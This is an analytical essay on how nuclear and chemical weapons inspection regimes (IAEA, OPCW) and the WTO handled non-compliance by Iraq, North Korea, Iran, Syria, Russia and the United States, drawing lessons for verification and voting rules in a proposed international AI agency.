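According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the safeguards agreements that NPT members without nuclear weapons must sign last indefinitely, though an agreement lapses if the state leaves the treaty. The IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), commits the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state declares this material, and inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, and leave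 seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

Even after a state signs a safeguards agreement, the IAEA must obtain its consent to each inspector. In August 2025 Iran rejected two inspectors who had mistakenly taken some pages describing an enrichment plant back to Vienna. The agency had already returned the pages, and it called the rejection unjustified in its quarterly report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

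Routine inspections concentrate on declared sites. To extend inspections to undeclared sites, the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. According to the IAEA, states that adopt it must describe all aspects of their nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors broader access. But the protocol is a separate agreement that no state has to accept. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021.

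The agency also has an older power, the special inspection, which it can request when a state's information is inadequate. The two sides consult, and any extra access requires the state's agreement. If they disagree, the Board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it at once. A state that still refuses is in breach, but the inspectors still have no access. The agency carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992 at the government's invitation. In 1993 it requested one in North Korea, which refused.

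The accused state cannot prevent a finding of non-compliance. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board for a formal finding. The Board can make this finding by a simple majority of the members voting, and no member has a veto. The Statute then requires the Board to report the state to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but sets no deadline.

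| Step | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | The state's, once, when it signs |
| Choice of inspectors | The state's, for each person |
| Additional Protocol | The state's, separately |
| Special inspection | The state must in practice open the site |
| Finding of non-compliance | A majority of the Board's votes |
| Referral | A majority of the Board's votes |
| Sanctions or force | Nine Security Council votes and no veto |

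The Board has some discretion over which states it finds in non-compliance. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, probably because it was cooperating. VCDNP, a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history (VCDNP, 2022).

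### Iraq before and after 1991

Under Iraq's 1972 safeguards agreement, inspectors in the 1980s visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and accounted for its declared material. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on uranium enrichment for a bomb in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors did not ask to see those buildings, so Iraq did not have to refuse them access.

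After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to build one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel. The uranium was under safeguards, but inspectors visited only every six months, so Iraq would have had time to work on the bomb before the next inspection. Coalition bombing interrupted the work in January 1991.

The ceasefire terms gave inspectors far greater powers. Under Security Council Resolution 687, they could go anywhere in Iraq and destroy what they found. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were chasing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. That September, troops held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to return documents about the weapons programme. The inspectors kept the documents, and by February 1994 the IAEA had removed the last of Iraq's weapons-usable uranium.

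These inspections worked well, but only because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions that the Security Council would not lift until Iraq disarmed. Even so, Iraq hid much of its programme's history until Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British air strikes. They did not return for nearly four years.

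On 7 March 2003, after inspectors had returned to Iraq, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's head, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own search afterwards confirmed the inspectors' finding and showed that the programme had ended in 1991. Brundage's two requirements for an AI agency were access and credibility. In 2003 the IAEA had access but could not persuade the US government.

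### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off signing a safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Less than a year after inspections began, IAEA chemists dated samples from the plant and found that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times.

American satellite images suggested that two undeclared sites held the waste from this work. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of them, using the images as evidence. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and on 12 March gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

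Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member must explain these events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but nobody has to approve the explanation. The notice period is meant to give the Council time to act.

The IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and referred it to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon and would not let inspectors set aside selected rods for later measurement, which could have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made in earlier years.

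The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor, then negotiated. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, which held for eight years. But the reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea was secretly acquiring technology to enrich uranium. When the United States confronted it over this in October 2002, the agreement collapsed. North Korea cut the seals, expelled the inspectors and, on 10 January 2003, announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

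The other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council took no action. North Korea reported that it had extracted plutonium from the 8,000 spent fuel rods, which had been under seal throughout the freeze. It tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed broad sanctions five days later.

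The freeze delayed North Korea's bomb, and construction of two much larger reactors never resumed. But the spent fuel stayed in the country, so North Korea had a usable supply of plutonium within months of breaking the agreement.

### South Africa's disclosure

South Africa built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the NPT, so it was not violating the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. He announced the former programme in March 1993 and invited the IAEA to inspect any site it had doubts about.

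Verification was still difficult. Inspectors had to reconstruct years of production at South Africa's enrichment plant to confirm that the country had kept no bomb material. The plant's uranium accounts did not balance exactly, but the inspectors had its daily operating records and could question the staff. After about two years of work, they found no sign that South Africa's declaration was incomplete.

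South Africa no longer had much use for its nuclear bombs. Soviet influence in the region was declining, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the government wanted to end its isolation. It had already decided to give up the bombs, and the inspectors helped it prove that it had done so. Their job would have been much harder, even with the same records, if the South African staff had wanted to deceive them.

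### Iran from the first referral to the 2015 deal

The first referral of Iran went fairly smoothly. After an opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, inspectors spent three years investigating them. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. That July the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions and tightened them several times by 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour.

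After the referral, Iran stopped voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol, so inspectors had less access just as the dispute got worse. It also went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 while under sanctions. American and European restrictions on its oil exports and banks then badly hurt its economy, and serious negotiations began in 2013.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, and to keep only about 203 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and accept monitoring of its centrifuge workshops. In return, it received sanctions relief.

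The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The resolution cancelled the earlier sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, and was due to expire after ten years, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Under an unusual procedure called snapback, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia or China could not use its veto to block the sanctions' return.

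Iran kept to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal while the United States was in it and for a year afterwards. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began abandoning its commitments step by step in May 2019 and stopped observing them altogether in February 2021.

### Losing track of the programme

To account for a state's nuclear material, inspectors start from a quantity they have measured, add what the state has since produced and subtract what it has used. Cameras and seals record what happens between measurements. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

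In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that monitored its work under the 2015 deal. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that, as a result, the agency lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and cannot restore it. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in declared plants but could not tell how many others Iran had made.

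They could still measure the uranium until June 2025. The agency's estimate for the 13th of that month is the last good one.

| Uranium enriched to | Amount on 13 June 2025 (kg) | Change since previous quarterly report (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 | +169.7 |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 | +515.6 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 | −90.4 |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 | +32.3 |
| In other chemical forms | 834.4 | 0 |
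| Total | 9,874.9 | +627.3 |

Iran's total stockpile of enriched uranium was almost 49 times what the 2015 deal had allowed. The 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent matter most, because they need relatively little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent typical of weapons. They contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's "significant quantities" of 25 kilograms. Grossi, the agency's head, similarly estimated that Iran could make up to ten bombs from this material but stressed that it did not have one, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

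### From the Board's finding to war

The IAEA Board's finding of 12 June 2025 was mostly about past activity. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns three undeclared locations from a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up the sites, given explanations the agency did not find credible, and failed to account for nuclear material or contaminated equipment.

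Nineteen of the 35 members of the IAEA Board voted to find that Iran had failed to meet its inspection obligations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, DW reports. The Board put off deciding whether to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

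Israel must have planned the attack well before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause it. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and bombed three nuclear sites. The IAEA suspended inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. The first interruption therefore resulted from the bombing, not from an Iranian refusal. Iran's refusal came on 2 July, when it enacted a law suspending cooperation.

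Inspectors regained some access. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities; the other was an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

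Sanctions had returned by then. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, in August 2025, while it was still available. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old resolutions came back into force on 28 September. The European Union's diplomatic service treats all six as binding, but Iran considers the process "null and void". Snapback formally restored the sanctions without the risk of a veto, but Russia and China, two of the states whose trade mattered most to Iran, also reject it.

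On 20 November the Board asked for a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. In early February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It could not tell what the vehicles were doing. American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi advising on verification, and planned technical talks in Vienna the following week.

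On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting several nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped its inspections once more. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and its later reports, inspectors visited no facility in Iran from then until early June, and afterwards entered only the Bushehr power station.

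The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The four Western sponsors admitted that the referral was late. Their statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists five meetings at which the Board put off a mandatory report to give Iran more time. The Security Council discussed the case on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto new sanctions.

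By November 2026, inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites. They did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was, although diplomats believed it was in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

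Even full access might not settle what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. If inspectors dug through the rubble and recovered 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the missing 40.9 would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, just short of a significant quantity. Iran could blame the bombing for the loss, and inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise.

### Whether war excuses a refusal

Iran argues that nobody can expect routine inspections in a country under attack. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Iranian state outlet Press TV reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, complained in November that critics were reversing cause and effect and blaming the victim. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei also argued that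 the attacks caused the supposed violations, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

Part of this argument is persuasive. The IAEA's own members have resolved that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. The danger also had not passed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the week of the September vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. International law also excuses a state from a duty while events beyond the state's control make that duty materially impossible to perform.

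The Western powers reply that Iran is unwilling to cooperate. In November they accused it of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented visits to the bombed sites, Murphy reports. Grossi had told Iran in February that it could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of threats.

Iran's failure to give the agency a written report on its uranium weakens its case. It owed the agency that report, and nobody would have had to enter a damaged tunnel to produce it. The agency also offered to review the design of the Isfahan plant in an office in Tehran, but Iran did not arrange the meeting. Baghaei's argument also does not apply to the failures that the Board identified on 12 June 2025, before the bombing began.

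Iran may have a better reason for refusing, which it states less openly. If a report on the uranium's location leaked, the United States and Israel could use it to choose targets. Iran complained in November that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep its data confidential. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is unusually sharp here because the states demanding the information have already bombed the sites. The refusal is therefore understandable, though Iran would behave the same way if it were hiding uranium for a bomb.

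### What went wrong in each case

| Case | What came to light | What the state refused | What others did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq to 1991 | Almost nothing | Nothing; inspectors did not ask | Went to war over Kuwait | Defeat exposed the programme |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Most of the programme | Documents and sites; all inspections from 1998 to 2002 | Sanctions, bombing, invasion | No programme left |
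| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium | Two waste sites, then all inspections | Offered a deal; broad sanctions only after a test | Nuclear weapons |
| South Africa | Six dismantled bombs | Nothing | Verified the disclosure | Disarmed |
| Iran | Secret sites and unexplained uranium | Explanations, monitoring, bombed sites | Sanctions, a deal, American exit, war | Uranium unaccounted for |

Inspectors in Iraq before 1991 and in Iran before 2002 checked what the government had declared and missed what it hadn't. An AI agency that could visit only declared data centres would likewise miss undeclared ones. Chip sales records and satellite images would help it find them, but it would also need a right to enter them. Putting that right in an optional protocol would be a mistake, since Iran twice stopped applying its protocol during a dispute. A compulsory right may keep some states from joining,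 but those that did join would have accepted inspections of undeclared sites.

North Korea was mainly a failure of enforcement. Inspectors caught it within a year, so in the compliance condition d, the chance of detection, was high, but f, the chance that others would act, was low. The Security Council had more than three years between the second referral and the bomb test. An AI agency might have far less time. The Board took fifteen months to refer Iran after its finding, and in Gan's example a country six months behind in AI can catch up in twelve months. An AI agreement could make penalties start automatically after a finding unless a majority of members voted to stop them. Experience with snapback suggests this would help, but only to the extent that the important trading partners went along.

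Iran's record fits neither explanation well. The country kept building centrifuges even though inspectors knew a great deal about its programme after 2003 and the Security Council repeatedly sanctioned it. Iran accepted strict limits only when it was offered sanctions relief, and abandoned them after that relief ended.

The compliance condition leaves out rewards, but it is easy to add one. Let B be the benefit others promise a state for complying, and h the chance, as the state sees it, that they will keep the promise. Complying is then better than cheating if

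h × B > G − d × f × L

With invented values of 100 for G, 0.9 for d, 0.6 for f and 120 for L, cheating is worth about 35. If B is 50, a state that puts h at 0.9 expects 45 from complying, so it complies. If it puts h at 0.5, it expects only 25, so it cheats, even though the inspectors are equally good in both cases.

When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it gave Iran, and probably other states considering a deal with Washington, less reason to expect that such a deal would be honoured. Libya's experience may have had a similar effect. It gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their bombs. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same doubt, because each would wonder whether the other's next leader would honour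 it. The two countries could deliver benefits in small steps, each following a verified concession, so that neither lost much if the other quit. But small steps would not protect a state that had given up something it could not quickly rebuild.

Withdrawal is a related danger. North Korea kept its fuel rods when it left the NPT in 2003, and in November 2026 Iranian clerics urged their government to consider leaving, according to a headline on Naharnet. To guard against this, the MIRI draft treaty on superintelligence would make a departing state surrender its large chip clusters first. But a state determined to leave could refuse, as North Korea would surely have refused to hand over its rods. It would be safer to keep some of what a state needs for breakout outside its control from the beginning, for example by using chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew permission.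 However, a state with its own chip industry would not have to accept such chips.

Records also have to survive the loss of access. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after six months could recount the chips, but they could not tell which models had been trained on them unless tamper-resistant logs had kept running. Even then, the operator might have destroyed the logs or copied a forbidden model elsewhere. Inspectors could never be sure that they had found every copy of a model, whereas they can finish accounting for uranium once they have found all of it.

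## What happens when the violator has a veto or a protector

Iran has no veto and has relied on Russia and China to protect it in the Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI states, could each protect themselves with their own veto. The OPCW has dealt with both Syria, which Russia protected, and Russia itself, so its record shows what an AI agency might face.

### An inspection no state has requested

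On paper, the OPCW is better placed than the IAEA to inspect a powerful member. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member facing a challenge inspection may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council has 41 members and can stop the inspection only if 31 of them vote to do so. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as any nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it.

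But another member has to request the inspection first, and none ever has. During the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2019) suggests that members thought a request over Syria would be too politically risky and feared that a failed inspection would damage the procedure. An accuser also has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its spies. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused would gain a public victory.

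Making inspections harder to block did not lead members to request them. In 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council told inspectors to visit any suspicious Syrian site that a member named, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council gave itself no power to stop these visits, yet no member used the procedure.

In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. One target was the Barzah research centre near Damascus, where OPCW inspectors had found no violation the year before. A request would have forced the Syrian government to either admit inspectors or openly break the treaty,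 though it would not have punished Syria for the attack.

Trapp notes that the host of a chemical inspection can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 120 hours after notification. Chemical traces may survive five days of cleaning. An AI agency could copy the voting rule but would need faster access, because a government could delete a model in minutes.

### Syria under Russian protection

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid air strikes, which Western states were threatening after sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, that August. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons instead. The declared stockpile left the country in 2014, and inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The plan succeeded while both Russia and the United States wanted the weapons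 eliminated.

Reports of new chemical attacks soon followed. The OPCW's Director-General set up one team to investigate the attacks and another to look for gaps in Syria's declaration. Both worked with Syria's consent. Trapp, who spent 13 years at the OPCW, thinks this flexibility had a drawback. Because members had not negotiated the teams' terms, the teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and governments that disliked their conclusions could attack their procedures.

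Neither team had a mandate to say who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify the perpetrators, and its investigators attributed several attacks to Syrian forces. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. Two days later, the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the investigation that November, and it closed.

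Other states then moved the work to the OPCW's annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. In June 2018, after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, a special session voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Opponents argued that the decision amounted to amending the Convention and intruded on the Security Council's powers. They lost again that November, when members voted 99 to 27 to approve a budget for the new investigators.

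In 2020 the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office, the Oman Observer reports. Russia and China voted against the suspension.

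Despite the suspension, Syria's government had still not met any of the Council's demands when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government's envoy to the OPCW said Assad's government had used chemical weapons as late as 5 December 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*. The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, so this date needs independent confirmation.

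Inspectors have learned much more since Assad fell. Syria had declared 26 locations, but OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited over 20 locations, found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and received thousands of pages of documents. Some evidence was missing even with a cooperative government. The Syrian army was investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo.

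In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal that 67 states sponsored, according to DW. The 2021 decision required Syria to meet all the Council's demands first, and as of May it had met none. The members had made the restoration possible in November 2025 by adopting OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council take partial progress into account, though they denied that it set a precedent. Restoring Syria's rights was probably sensible, since continuing to punish a government that was opening its sites would have given it less reason to cooperate. But it also shows that members may relax a penalty's written conditions when they like the new government.

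### The allegations against Russia

Russia is a harder case because it can veto Security Council action against itself. On 1 May 2024 the US State Department accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. According to the Kyiv Independent, the OPCW responded that Russia and Ukraine had accused each other, that the information from both was "insufficiently substantiated", and that neither had formally requested an investigation.

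Ukraine then asked for technical assistance, which allowed OPCW experts to collect testimony and have samples analysed without opening a formal case against Russia. The experts published three reports between November 2024 and June 2025. In each, laboratories confirmed that samples contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, as OPCW (2025) notes. Ukraine had collected the samples itself. For the first report, the experts checked the samples' chain of custody but did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical, according to SpaceWar.

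The three reports covered five incidents. In March Ukraine (2026) told the Executive Council that it had recorded more than 12,500 incidents, so the OPCW had examined about one in 2,500. Later that year, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence put the count above 13,300 in *Over 13,300 cases of russia’s use of chemical agents on the battlefield*. These figures come from a country at war with the accused, but the gap is too large for occasional visits to close. If tear gas use is as common as Ukraine says, the reports have not stopped it.

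Russia's diplomats dismissed the reports as baseless, according to TASS. In July 2026 they told the Council that Ukraine had used chloropicrin twice that year, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. In November the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that Moscow expected OPCW experts to visit in 2027. Russia therefore still seems to see some value in the OPCW's findings, at least when they might help its case.

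Other members penalized Russia politically in November 2023 by not re-electing it to the Executive Council, although it remains a member of the OPCW. The 2018 decision also lets the OPCW help a state identify who attacked it, if the state asks. None of the three reports on Ukraine identifies an attacker, so the OPCW has not yet tested that power against Russia.

### The end of the North Korea sanctions panel

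Russia also used its veto to stop the monitoring of another state it protects. From 2009 a UN panel of eight experts investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions, and the Security Council renewed its mandate each year. By early 2024 the panel was looking into North Korean arms shipments to Russia. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal, though 13 of the 15 members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

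The sanctions survived because they had no expiry date. Russia had wanted to add one but could not do so alone. A veto can end only measures that need renewal, and the sanctions stay in force until the Council votes to end them.

In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including the shipment of up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024. Its second report, in October 2025, estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024.

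The new team can publish findings that Russia would have tried to suppress. But the old panel included Russian and Chinese experts and reported to the Security Council, so it was harder for those two governments to dismiss its conclusions as Western propaganda. The new team consists of the United States and ten of its allies and close partners. It continued much of the monitoring with less authority and, like the old panel, could not make Russia stop buying the weapons.

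### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

A state can disable an institution even without a veto in the Security Council. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven judges, and each appeal needed three. Members appoint the judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their authority, missed deadlines and treated earlier rulings as binding. From 2017 it blocked every appointment, under both Republican and Democratic presidents. By December 2019 only one judge was left, so the Appellate Body could no longer hear new cases.

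The World Trade Organization's first-stage panels can still rule on disputes, but a losing state can now block a ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the United States appealed the following month. Other countries, including Indonesia and India, have also blocked rulings this way.

In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitrators and to accept the result. More than fifty WTO members now belong, counting each EU country separately. The arbitrators decided their first case, about Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, in December 2022. In July 2025 they ruled for the European Union in a dispute over Chinese court orders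 that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

The substitute solves the problem among states that still want binding rulings, including one great power, but it does not bind the United States, which has not joined. Supporters of an AI agency should expect the same limit. If one of the two leading AI states refused to cooperate, a substitute body could settle disputes among the others but would have no authority over that state.

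### What the workarounds achieved

The OPCW's majority votes achieved the most, because they kept an investigation going inside an organisation that included Russia and Syria. Russia could denounce the investigators but could not cut off their budget. The votes were possible only because the Convention already allowed them. Members of the World Trade Organization were used to appointing judges by consensus, and most did not want to break that habit to overrule the United States.

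Naming a perpetrator without punishing it achieved less. It raised the chance of detection (d in the compliance condition) but had little effect on the chance that others act (f). Syria kept hiding details of its chemical weapons programme for another four years. The OPCW's investigators did pass evidence to a separate UN body that helps national prosecutors, so individual officials may still face trial. Such prosecutions could matter for AI if a government's violation depended on a few scientists who wanted to travel or work abroad.

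Substitute bodies are easiest to create because they need no consent from the state that blocked the original, but they tend to include only like-minded states. This narrow membership matters less when the facts are easy to check, as when satellite images and captured debris can confirm a shipment of shells. It would matter more for AI if the evidence were a confidential test that outsiders could not repeat.

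### Voting rules for an AI agency

Six votes from the nuclear and chemical cases show how much an organisation's method of counting abstentions matters. The shares of votes cast exclude states that abstained.

| Decision | For | Against | Share of votes cast | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW may name perpetrators (2018) | 82 | 24 | 77% | 42% |
| OPCW Council's demands on Syria (2020) | 29 | 3 | 91% | 71% |
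| OPCW suspends Syria's rights (2021) | 87 | 15 | 85% | 45% |
| UN renews North Korea panel (2024) | 13 | 1 | 93% | 87% |
| IAEA finds Iran in non-compliance (2025) | 19 | 3 | 86% | 54% |
| IAEA refers Iran (2026) | 23 | 3 | 88% | 66% |

All six would pass if the rule were two-thirds of votes cast, but only two would pass if it were two-thirds of all members. Even the referral of Iran would then fail by one vote. If every permanent member of the Security Council had a veto, all six would fail. Some states that abstained might have voted differently under another rule, but many governments clearly prefer not to take sides against a great power's friend. An AI agency should therefore not count their abstentions as votes against a finding.

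The agency could use different rules for different decisions. Inspectors would publish their factual findings without a vote. An inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council voted to stop it, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A formal finding of a violation would need two-thirds of votes cast, and the accused state would not vote. The inspectors' mandate would have no expiry date, and officials would stay in office until the members chose successors, so that no state could close the agency by blocking a renewal or an appointment.

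The United States and China might refuse to join on these terms. Both accepted voting rules without a veto in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they may value advanced AI far more than chemical weapons. One compromise is to let them keep a veto over collective penalties but not over inspections or published findings. Other members could still impose their own trade restrictions. The compromise would weaken enforcement somewhat, but the Security Council would be unlikely to act against either state anyway.

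Another compromise would keep states with little at stake from outvoting the major AI powers. Suppose the ten members with the most computing power formed a separate group. If one of the ten were accused, a finding against it would need two-thirds of all votes cast and the support of five of the other nine. No single state could block it. China might still object that the group contained too many American allies, so choosing the ten would be as contentious as the voting rule.

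A council with only two members, as in one version of MIRI's draft treaty, cannot decide by majority vote. The START treaties had this problem. Wasil and colleagues report that American and Russian officials resolved earlier disputes in a confidential commission that decided by consensus. But Russia attended no sessions of the commission's successor between October 2021 and January 2023, when the United States formally accused it of non-compliance. Russia suspended its participation in New START the next month. A neutral technical body with authority to publish its findings would at least give other governments an independent account when the two parties disagree.

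### Evidence that a great power accepts adverse findings

A great power's signature on a treaty is weak evidence that it will accept being bound, because it may not expect anyone to use the treaty against it. Its behaviour after losing a case is much better evidence, especially if complying required a sacrifice and it could have blocked or ignored the finding.

Powerful states sometimes comply with trade rulings against them. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs, and President George W. Bush lifted them within a month. He may not have acted mainly out of respect for the ruling, since the European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. The United States also kept the right to impose similar tariffs later.

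The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a milder example. The United States and Russia both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. They accepted extra reporting and visits from the Executive Council, and Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. But Trapp notes that the members avoided invoking the Convention's article on sanctions, and both states already intended to destroy the weapons. They also had to admit only a delay, which is easier than admitting a secret programme.

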